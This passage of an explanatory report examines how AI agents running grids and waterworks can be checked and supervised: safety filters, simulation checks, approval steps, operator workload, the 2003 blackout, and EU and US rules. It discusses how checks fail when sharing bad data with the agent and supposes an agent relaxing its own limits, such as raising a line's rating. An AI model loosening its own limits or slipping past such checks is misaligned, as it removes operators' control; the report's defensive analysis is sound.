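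Filters suit language models because a filter can check a command regardless of how the model produced it. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes safety mechanisms for such controllers as ways to bound the model's error or filter it out before it reaches the plant. If the ordinary control loop can absorb small disturbances, a bounded error leaves the plant near its intended state. A language model can write a number that is wrong by any amount, so the bound has to come from outside the model. The survey also covers monitors that enforce rules about the order of actions. In the earlier grid example, such a rule could require line C to be connected before the agent disconnects line A.

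### Testing the command in a simulation

Writing a function h for every limit on a power grid is difficult. A simulation check, such as Rafy's TwinGridShield, instead tries the proposed command in a twin first. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so every command has to pass through the check. In symbols, the check releases an action a only if

a has a valid format, and f(x, a) is in S

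where x is the estimated state of the grid and f(x, a) is the state that the twin predicts. S contains the states in which the grid is still in one piece, no line or generator exceeds its limits, and the total load cut and the cuts to critical customers are within set amounts. If an action fails, the check sends no command, lists the limits that the action would have broken, and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

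Rafy tested the check on a standard model grid with 14 nodes. In place of a language model, a program proposed random actions, most of them deliberately unsafe. In 500 trials it proposed 421 unsafe actions, such as disconnecting a line when that would overload another. TwinGridShield released none of them, while a check of the format alone released all 421 because each was a properly written command. The simulation added a median delay of only 0.18 milliseconds per check on this small grid.

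The zero is little evidence of safety on a real grid, as Rafy points out. Rafy used the same simplified model to label actions as unsafe and to check them, so the result shows only that the software follows its own rule. When Rafy made the two differ by adding random errors of up to 20% to the load at each node, the check accepted 5.6% of the unsafe actions. That is far below the 30% already mentioned for line ratings that were 20% too high, because errors in load partly cancel out.

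Engineers can allow for this by using lower ratings in the check than in their records. If a line might carry only 80 MW instead of the recorded 100 MW, the check can use 80. The grid then loses the use of a fifth of that line's capacity whenever the record was right, and the check will reject some safe actions.

TwinGridShield also doesn't cover voltage, the grid's stability in the seconds after a change, or failures that spread from line to line. It tests one action at a time, so it can miss an unsafe plan whose steps are each acceptable. For example, an agent might stop the tank's pump at 3.0 m for half an hour, just before the evening peak. The level falls to 1.5 m, which still meets the fire reserve, so the command passes. Demand then rises to 400 m³ per hour, more than the pump can deliver, and the level falls below the reserve whatever the agent does next.

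### A control-room twin with an approval step

Some designs require human approval after the software checks. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a twin of the Greek transmission grid that answers operators' questions. A language model chooses from nine permitted tools, and conventional software does the calculations. The model can't type a result into its answer, so it refers to each result by an identifier, and separate software inserts the number with its unit and time. Three of the tools run only after an operator approves them.

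The system succeeded in 93.7% of 590 test runs. But the three tools that need approval only run simulations and forecasts, and none switches equipment. In the tests, a program played the operator and approved the proposals, so the results don't show whether people would approve carefully. In three runs, the model wrongly proposed simulating the failure of one line when the request had named two. The approval step still worked correctly in those runs, since nothing ran without permission.

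A number can also match the solver's output exactly and still describe the grid poorly. To reconstruct a given hour, the twin divides the country's total measured load equally among the 20 loads in its model. That may be good enough for exploring a question, but an operator would need the actual loads to decide whether a particular line could carry more power.

### What each method takes for granted

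| Method | What must be right about the model | What must be right about the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Nothing during operation, but engineers must have chosen a limit that leaves enough time to act | Its own sensor |
| Simplex | How the plant responds to the simple controller | The present state |
| Safety filter | How the plant responds to each command, and what the equipment can do | The present state, updated often |
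| Simulation check | Every limit and connection that matters to the command | The state estimate from which the simulation starts |

Simplex, filters and simulation checks usually get their information about the plant's current state from the same source as the agent. If that information is wrong, they can fail together with the agent, however well each one works.

Suppose the tank stands at 4.2 m, but a faulty sensor reads 3.7 m. The agent decides to add 0.6 m before the evening peak. The twin predicts a level of 4.3 m, which is below the limit, so the simulation check approves the command, but the water would actually reach 4.8 m. A more accurate simulation wouldn't help, because the calculation is already correct for a tank at 3.7 m. If the agent kept pumping, the safety filter would let the water rise even higher, stopping it only when the sensor read 4.5 m and the tank was full.

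The float switch has much less information about the tank than the twin does, but it detects the water without using the faulty level sensor, so it stops the pump at 4.5 m.

Qianxue Xia also found, on a simulated distribution grid, that corrupted data can mislead both an agent and its check. Asking the AI how confident it is doesn't solve the problem either. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, who develop AI systems with separate physics checks, note in *GURU* (2026) that a model's confidence has the same blind spots as the model.

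Even a few errors shared by an agent and the check on its commands can account for most of the unsafe commands that reach the plant. Suppose 1% of the agent's commands are unsafe, and the check misses 1% of those. If their errors are independent, one command in 10,000 is unsafe and gets through. If instead a tenth of the agent's errors come from data that also mislead the check, it misses all of these, and about one command in 900 is unsafe and gets through. Making the check ten times better at catching the other errors improves this only to about one in 990. A second sensor would help far more, because it could reveal that the data are wrong.

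A second sensor helps most if it has little in common with the first. HSE recommends separating wiring, power supplies and maintenance as well as sensors, and using different technologies. Two identical sensors in the same pipe might clog at the same time, and one technician could miscalibrate both.

A twin can help find a faulty sensor, provided it treats a mismatch between the reading and its model as a possible fault instead of adjusting the model until the mismatch disappears. At Buncefield the tank's level reading stayed flat for two and a half hours while petrol was still flowing in. A twin that compared the level with the flow from the pipeline could have raised an alarm long before the tank overflowed, although it would have needed flow data that the control room didn't have readily available. A sensor that drifts by a few millimetres a day would be harder to catch.

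Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for failed or outdated signals, which can also stop the protection from causing damage. If an F-16's navigation system wrongly reports that the aircraft is upside down, an automatic recovery could fly it into the ground. The recovery system therefore doesn't act when a system it depends on has failed. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection, so someone still has to notice the warning and fly the aircraft.

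### Harms without a simple limit

A float switch works because overflow happens at a known height. Many failures that an agent could cause have no such threshold. A battery promised to two grid operators shows a normal voltage, temperature and charge until both need it. If an agent cuts off the same district every hot evening, each cut is an ordinary switching operation. When a thousand waterworks start their pumps at once, no site's interlock measures their total demand.

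Engineers can write rules against some of these harms. TwinGridShield limits how much load an agent may cut from critical customers, and a register could reject a second claim on the same reserve. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand and keep the agent from changing it, since checking a command against a limit is useless if the agent has relaxed that limit. Applying a rule may also require information that no sensor provides, such as which households depend on medical equipment.

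### Plants that cannot simply stop

Interlocks also need a safe state to move to. Stopping the pump keeps a tank from overflowing, but it is safe only for a limited time. If the float switch trips at 4.5 m during the day, the town keeps drawing 300 m³ per hour, so the level reaches the fire reserve after an hour and the tank is empty half an hour later. If the switch doesn't reset itself, somebody has to find the fault and restart the pump before the level reaches the fire reserve.

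Some plants need continuous work to stay safe, even after the process has stopped. HSE gives the example of emergency cooling, which needs power and water. Those supplies then count as part of the safety system and have to be as reliable as the rest of it. Aircraft have a similar problem because they can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a backup controller could fly the plane in a safe circle.

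A power grid cannot be made safe by switching everything off. In the earlier example with two lines, if a relay disconnects line A because of a fault, line B is overloaded and its relay may disconnect it as well. If it does, both relays have worked as intended, but the area has lost its supply. A grid agent therefore needs a backup that can keep the grid running, such as a conventional optimiser or a trained operator. Holding the last approved settings can work for a few minutes, until demand changes too much.

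Blocking a command can be harmful for the same reason. Suppose a line with a limit of 80 MW is carrying 95 MW, and the agent finds an action that would reduce this to 82 MW. TwinGridShield's rule would reject the action because the predicted state is still outside the limits, and the line would stay at 95 MW. A safety filter of the kind Ames and colleagues describe could allow this partial improvement, because h is negative outside the safe set and the condition then requires the plant to move back towards the edge. With a check that only accepts or rejects, an operator would have to approve the 82 MW plan while the line heats up.

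## Can people still supervise a plant that runs itself?

An operator needs time to judge a plan before approving it, and the time available depends on what the agent controls. Protective relays disconnect faulty equipment in milliseconds. Frequency control, which keeps generation equal to demand, works in seconds. Dispatch, which sets how much each generator produces, takes minutes, and planning takes hours or days. Nobody can approve a relay's action before it happens, and a few seconds are rarely enough to judge anything else. Dispatch and planning may leave enough time, depending on how many decisions arrive and how well the operator knows the state of the plant.

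### Approving, sampling and setting limits

The A-CPES framework describes five ways to run an agent, called closing modes. The agent does the same work in all five. Zhang, Sun and colleagues distinguish the modes by how far the agent's output can go before a person steps in.

| Mode | What a person does | Time scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reads the output, which changes nothing by itself | Any | A report on last week's pumping |
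| Advisory | Approves every round | Hours to days | Tomorrow's generation plan |
| Approval | Checks selected stages of the agent's work | Minutes to hours | Revising generation during the day |
| Envelope | Sets limits and steps in when the agent leaves them | Seconds to minutes | Voltage control, battery scheduling |
| Negotiation | Audits deals afterwards | The market's settlement cycle | Pooling many small generators and batteries |

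The names are slightly misleading, because a person approves everything in advisory mode but only a sample in approval mode. Zhang, Sun and colleagues choose a mode based on how much information from different parts of the system a decision needs, how hard a mistake would be to reverse, and how long people have to react. They would use approval mode to revise generation during the day, because they argue that an operator in advisory mode couldn't absorb the agent's whole output and act on it within a fifteen-minute cycle. They give no measurements of how long dispatchers take.

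A separate scale sets how much authority the agent has. Level A0 means no agent at all.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| A1, read-only | Retrieve information | Every source has a label, and engineers can replay each run |
| A2, advisory | Also propose solutions to permitted kinds of problem | People can explain why they accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3, bounded orchestration | Also relax certain limits when posing a problem, but not carry out the result | In rare conditions, its choice of limits reflects their physical importance |
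| A4, bounded loop | Also act within set limits and make a set amount of commitments | Every intermediate state stays within limits, and no commitments conflict |
| A5, supervised | Use all of these powers | Staff have practised taking over in a range of rare conditions |

The scale has no level for unsupervised operation, in which no person approves commands or watches closely enough to intervene in time. But an agent at A4 or A5 is unsupervised in practice if the operator can't keep up with it.

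### One operator and 480 decisions an hour

If a water company has 40 pumping stations and its agent makes one decision for each station every five minutes, the agent makes 480 decisions an hour. An operator who has to approve them all would have 7.5 seconds for each, about as long as the Illinois model took to write a single command. That is enough time to press a button, but not to look up the tank's level, the demand forecast and the repair notices, and a legal duty to oversee the agent wouldn't give the operator more time.

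If a proper check takes two minutes, the company needs 16 operators to approve every decision. One operator can check 30 decisions an hour, or one in 16, so a single mistake has a 15 in 16 chance of going unseen. Repeated mistakes are easier to find. If the agent makes the same mistake at one station every five minutes, an operator checking at random will take 80 minutes on average to reach it, but the tank in the earlier examples can drain from 3.0 m to empty in an hour.

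The operator could instead set limits and review only the decisions that fall outside them. If 2% of decisions do, the operator has about ten to review each hour, or six minutes for each. That is manageable, but the operator no longer sees what the agent does within the limits, such as letting the refill level drop gradually over a summer.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the problems with its human operators worse. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the ones they can't automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

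Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

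The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to an emergency at an automated plant doesn't get that time. If the tank's pump stops at noon with the water at 3.0 m, the level reaches the fire reserve at half past twelve, so the operator could spend the whole half hour working out what the plant is doing.

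Operators cannot realistically supervise a plant by watching it constantly. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. They therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice if an alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

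Judging the computer's decisions is harder still. A company may install the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then ask a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." That is too strong for decisions that are easier to check than to make. An operator may be unable to find the cheapest schedule for 40 pumps, but can easily see that a proposed schedule would leave a tank below its fire reserve. Her conclusion is more convincing for a decision such as which limit to relax, because no simple test shows whether the agent chose well.

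### What experiments have measured

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly people step in when automation fails. In the study, 204 students directed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, software separated aircraft that were on course to come too close. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided what to do. In both groups, the software missed 6 of the 30 conflicts.

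Students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they resolved. Across both groups, students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they had reported more fatigue or a heavier workload than usual.

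During a 12-second delay, the draining tank would lose about 1 cm of water, but a delay that long would be far too long for frequency control. The delay could also be longer in a real plant, where an operator might wait months for a failure. These students knew the software might fail, and it failed in one case out of five. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) found that people supervising a simulated autopilot reacted more slowly after longer waits, even though no wait exceeded 92 seconds. They tested only 12 volunteers.

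Griffiths and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this pattern with expert operators on a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find it. Their setting is much closer to a control room, so the students' 12 seconds may not apply to trained operators. But a simulator session covers only hours of automation, so it can't show how years of watching affect operators' skills. There is still little direct evidence for or against Bainbridge's argument about that long-term effect.

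### Working with AI advice

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to advise operators in grid control rooms. It offers them several plans for relieving overloaded lines.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of advice in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed the results of 87. One group had no special support. A second had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms, a third had this plus on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI system. The AI detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

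In the two simpler faults, people with AI advice reacted and recovered significantly faster than those with only filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The AI made no significant difference to the outcome or error rate there, but with just over 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Filtering the alarms did reduce errors in this scenario compared with no support (p = 0.034), but this was one of about 30 comparisons between those two groups, so it could be due to chance. The results suggest that AI advice can help with ordinary faults and still fail to help in an emergency.

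Wrong advice can also make people's decisions worse. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors who saw only the AI's answer were wrong on 66% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on these questions. The tutors' expertise protected them only a little.

Tutoring is very different from plant control, and much of the research on reliance has a similar weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, found that the studies depend heavily on lay people and crowd workers, and that about a third only simulated the AI. The size of the effect on licensed operators is therefore uncertain.

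### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The operators had lost track of the grid's condition because conventional software had failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes two such failures that afternoon.

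One was at MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability for the area. Its state estimator normally ran every five minutes. At about 12:15 it produced a poor result because its model still showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on, then went to lunch. Staff discovered at about 14:40 that the runs were still off, but the estimator failed again because another line had disconnected at 14:02 and the model didn't reflect the change. An operator mistakenly said this line was in service. The estimator did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04.

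The other was at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its alarm software stalled soon after 14:14, and the company had no alarm to report such a failure. The server running the software failed at 14:41. The stalled software moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working. Charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling with flat lines, apparently without anyone noticing.

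The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that there was no sign of a problem. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. At 15:42 an operator told the technicians that nothing seemed to be updating. Another major line, Sammis-Star, failed just before 16:06, and the blackout began to spread.

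The operators had time to act. By 15:42 they had been without alarms for nearly an hour and a half, though FirstEnergy's computers had generally kept collecting valid measurements. The Task Force found in simulations that cutting demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept Sammis-Star from disconnecting, but the operators didn't know there was any reason to.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, not to events such as the failure of the alarm software. That is fair, since people had chosen to run the control room without a warning for failed alarms. Replacing the software would therefore not have been enough.

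### Seeing the plant through the software

Operators see a plant through the same software they are supervising. An AI agent can increase this dependence, because it may also choose which readings to show and write the summary. If the agent's estimate of the plant's state is wrong, operators may see a convincing but inaccurate account of the plant's condition.

The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* predicts that operators of new reactors will have few physical cues and will rely entirely on displays to know the plant's condition. Researchers at the Halden nuclear laboratory in Norway are studying what could go wrong. In one of their scenarios, described in slides published by SINTEF (2024), automatic systems work against each other and hide process failures from the operator.

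Operators therefore need some information that doesn't pass through the agent or its software. Bainbridge supported wiring the most important readings directly to displays. FirstEnergy had a few directly wired charts, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, which gave no useful warning. AEP's phone calls were a better independent source because they were based on equipment at the other end of the transmission line, but FirstEnergy's operators still believed their own screens. A control room needs a rule for such disagreements, such as requiring staff to check the equipment directly before dismissing an outside report.

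A simple timer could also have helped. If it had sounded whenever the alarm software failed to process a test signal sent every minute, FirstEnergy's operators would have learned of the software failure by about 14:16.

### The case for relying less on people

The 2003 blackout is also evidence for automation. One person forgot to restore a setting, another gave the wrong status for a line, and several dismissed correct warnings. Software running continuously could have reported the first major line loss at 15:05 by comparing FirstEnergy's valid measurements with a list of its lines.

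There may also be too few people to do the work. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that the workload grows with the grid, while the number of licensed dispatchers can't keep up. Apte expects "supervised and thoroughly vetted autonomous operations" to help small remote reactors, where the obstacle is the cost of staff. An overloaded operator without an agent might be no safer than an underprepared operator with one.

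If the operators of a manually controlled plant face 20 dangerous faults a year and fail to control one in 100, the plant has an accident every five years on average. An automatic system that reliably handles 18 of these faults leaves two a year for the operators.

| How often operators fail after automation | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| 1 takeover in 20 | 10 years |
| 1 takeover in 10 | 5 years, the same as before automation |
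| 1 takeover in 5 | 2.5 years |

In this example, automation makes the plant safer unless operators become more than ten times worse at taking over. The calculation assumes the automatic system causes no dangerous faults of its own. Bainbridge warned that designers' errors can be a major source of problems, so the real limit would be lower.

### Explanations and escalation

Explaining the agent's decisions may not help people supervise it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy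 or how much they relied on the AI. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, cites research that links harder tasks and more elaborate explanations to greater over-reliance.

An explanation is more useful if it includes a claim the operator can check. The Illinois model's temperature predictions can be checked, but its identical closing assessments can't. At the tank, "the level will be 2.7 m at half past two" is more useful than "this schedule is safe", because the operator can compare the predicted level with a separate gauge at that time.

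Another remedy is for the agent to escalate a decision, or pass it to a person, when its confidence is low. Suppose 1% of the water company's 480 hourly decisions are wrong, or about five an hour. If the agent escalates the 5% it is least confident about, the operator receives 24 decisions an hour and has two and a half minutes for each. If those 24 include three-quarters of the errors and the operator catches them all, about one error an hour still reaches a pump because the agent was too confident to escalate it.

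Escalations also tend to arrive together. A storm could make the agent uncertain about all 40 stations at once, and the operator would again have 7.5 seconds per decision. The company could have the local controllers hold safe setpoints while the operator deals with the most urgent stations. The agent should also escalate early enough for the operator to understand the situation, which at the tank means well before the water nears the fire reserve.

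### Staff who can take over

A plant that relies on people to take over needs enough operators with enough practice. One operator might cover 20 remote sites if the sites fail one at a time, but not if a fault in a shared model affects all 20 together. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. She thought that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

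Keeping operators in practice is expensive. Southern Nuclear (2021), a US operator of nuclear plants, says its reactor operators spend one week in the classroom and simulator for every five weeks of work. A company that uses an agent to save on staff may therefore have to spend some of the savings on training the people who remain. Bainbridge thought that operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they get so little experience on the job. She also pointed out that a simulator can't reproduce unknown faults, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

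Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose making regular drills a condition for keeping an agent at A4 or A5. Staff disconnect the agent, and the company measures whether the people on duty can do the agent's work in the time available. The drill can reveal a loss of staff skill that wouldn't appear in any measure of the agent's performance. The researchers report no trial of the idea, but it follows the emergency drills that grid operators already hold for equipment failures.

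A drill in calm weather shows little about how operators would cope in a storm, but disconnecting the agent during a storm could cause the accident that the drill is meant to prevent. The water company could run routine drills on the real plant and use a simulator for rare conditions. In the real drills, operators might run a few stations by hand while the float switches and local controllers stay in service. They would also need to practise with missing or wrong readings, since losing the agent may mean losing its displays too.

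Even then, it takes many drills to show that the staff are good enough. By the 3 ÷ n rule, operators must succeed in 30 drills in a row to give 95% confidence that they fail less than one time in ten, the break-even point in the earlier example. With one drill every three months, that would take seven and a half years, and some of the staff would have changed by then. With weekly simulator sessions, it would take about seven months, if the simulator is realistic enough for the sessions to count.

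Under the A-CPES rules, the agent should lose its level of autonomy after a failed drill, but the people who would take over its work have just shown that they can't do it in time. The company would need extra staff or a simpler way to run the plant while those people retrain, and it has to arrange this before it first connects the agent.

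## What do regulators and safety standards require?

A water company may be acting legally if it connects an AI agent without arranging for staff to take over. Governments have published plenty of advice on AI in plant control but few binding rules, and the EU's rules for high-risk AI don't apply to infrastructure yet. Older rules on staffing, grid reliability and safety equipment do apply, although regulators wrote most of them for people and conventional software.

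### What the cyber agencies advise

The most specific advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Europe and New Zealand. They ask owners of critical infrastructure to follow four principles:

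- Understand AI, including the particular risks it brings to a plant and how developers build it securely.
- Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established technology would do.
- Set up governance and testing, with clear responsibilities for everyone involved.
- Build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into the AI and the equipment connected to it.

The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm to people or property. Choosing the cheapest hour to run a pump is not obviously a safety decision, but deciding how far the fire reserve may fall is. An agent that can relax its own limits may therefore start making safety decisions without anyone changing its software.

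The agencies also write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", whatever tools they use. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices them. This advice doesn't forbid such control, so it could still allow something like Google's cooling system. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform to trigger the switch.

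Manual control may be a weak fallback. In a SANS Institute survey that The IT Nerd (2026) cites in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, so the rest need their conventional controllers to keep working. The SANS Institute is a security training organisation.

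CISA and its partners also prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access back in. This suits a twin that only advises, but a true digital twin writes setpoints and so needs a route to the controllers. Purdue's researchers avoided the problem by giving their twin separate equipment to command.

In May 2026 the American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies published stricter advice specifically on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person approve any high-impact action beforehand. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Read literally, this advice rules out an agent that runs a waterworks alone, at least until standards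 and testing methods mature.

The agencies wrote this advice for office computing, and although they also address it to infrastructure operators, it doesn't always suit infrastructure. They want an uncertain agent to stop and ask a person, but stopping partway through a sequence of switching actions is risky. Their advice to compare an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline suits infrastructure better. The comparison would catch an agent that had raised a power line's limit from 80 to 85 MW, provided the baseline included the limits and the agent couldn't edit it.

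In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency added ten practices for handling incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Both these practices and the December 2025 guidance are voluntary. But in a note to clients, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts that compliance expectations will rise and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced the risks. After an accident, a court or an insurer could well ask why a utility had ignored its own government's advice.

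### When the EU counts infrastructure AI as high-risk

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, gives three conditions for infrastructure AI. A system is high-risk only if it meets all of them:

- Its intended use is as a safety component.
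- It helps manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- The organisation using it is a "critical entity", which a national government designates under a separate EU directive.

The same software can therefore be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another. The draft also limits "safety component" to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting a danger, preventing damage or supervising another safety system. Software used only to improve efficiency, reduce costs or provide cybersecurity doesn't qualify.

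| Sector | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasting demand to optimise the grid, where other systems handle safety |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without directly triggering any change |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

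For water, the draft's high-risk example is an AI pressure sensor. An AI system that decides when every pump in a city runs could fall outside the high-risk class, as long as its purpose is to save electricity. The Act's introductory text partly explains this odd result. It describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, and a waterworks does need something to schedule its pumps.

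This follows the way the engineers separate control from protection, but it leaves out harms that no protective device detects, such as promising the same battery capacity twice.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give the Commission's non-binding interpretation of the Act. A court could read "safety component" more broadly, because the Act as adopted in 2024 also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. For AI built into machines, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the 2026 amendments remove products under the Machinery Regulation from the Act's direct application. The Commission can add AI requirements under that regulation instead.

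### What the high-risk duties demand, and from when

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect a week before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI embedded in products that already have their own safety legislation.

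Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. McCann FitzGerald notes that the duties are otherwise unchanged in substance.

Under the human oversight rules in Article 14 of the Act, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of this requires a person to approve each command, so closed-loop operation is legal. The Act also sets no minimum time per decision. A utility with one operator and 480 decisions an hour would have to argue that its oversight was effective, and an inspector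 would have to judge that argument without a numerical standard.

Two further provisions concern systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort the system's later inputs. A planner that never tests the schedules its model underrates has a similar problem. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". But changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial. For example, a provider could state in advance that monthly retraining may adjust a pump's efficiency between 0.9 and 1, and that every new version must pass a fixed set of tests.

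The Act is more permissive than the framework of Zhang, Sun and colleagues, who would repeat an agent's validation whenever its memory or tools change. How much protection is lost depends on the tests in the provider's plan. For infrastructure systems, the provider normally carries out the assessment itself, and no outside body has to approve those tests.

### What binds operators in the United States

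There appears to be no federal counterpart to the EU's high-risk class, so the rules depend on the sector.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a power reactor's controls, and required one to be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. Its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 defines levels of autonomy, from AI that offers people insights to machines that decide without human intervention, and the commission expects to scrutinize the higher levels more closely. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to revise its regulations within 18 months, so the staffing rules for a new reactor may differ from those for an old one.

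NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the companies that run the high-voltage grid, and violations can lead to fines. NERC appears to have no standard written specifically for AI. Its existing standards require companies to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators and to assess the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. They also require a monitor that warns operators when the alarm software fails, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. Under these standards, an AI agent could choose the switching actions, but the company would still need certified operators at the desks and would be responsible for any violation.

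Water has the weakest rules of the three. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated equipment, and to keep an emergency plan. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to have states inspect water systems' cybersecurity, but withdrew the requirement after a legal challenge. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices should never have been connected to the internet, or had default passwords or no password. A sector with these problems is poorly prepared to secure an AI agent that can control its pumps.

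NIST is working on guidance for all these sectors. Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026) announces a profile, or tailored version, of the institute's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Its examples include digital twins that manage data centres in an emergency without overloading the local utilities. It also lists the sector's strict requirements, including fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output). Developers can often remove most of the randomness they usually build into language models, but a slightly different wording in a log might still lead to a different command.

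### Failure rates and learned components

Operators can ask for a safety integrity level (SIL), which is more measurable than "trustworthy". IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four SILs for a safety function, such as stopping a pump before a tank overflows. Regulators such as HSE treat the standard as good practice, though it isn't itself a law. The failure rate required for each level depends on how often the plant needs the function. The last column uses the 3 ÷ n rule to show how long a single unchanged system would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate the level from operation alone.

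| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation to show the hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
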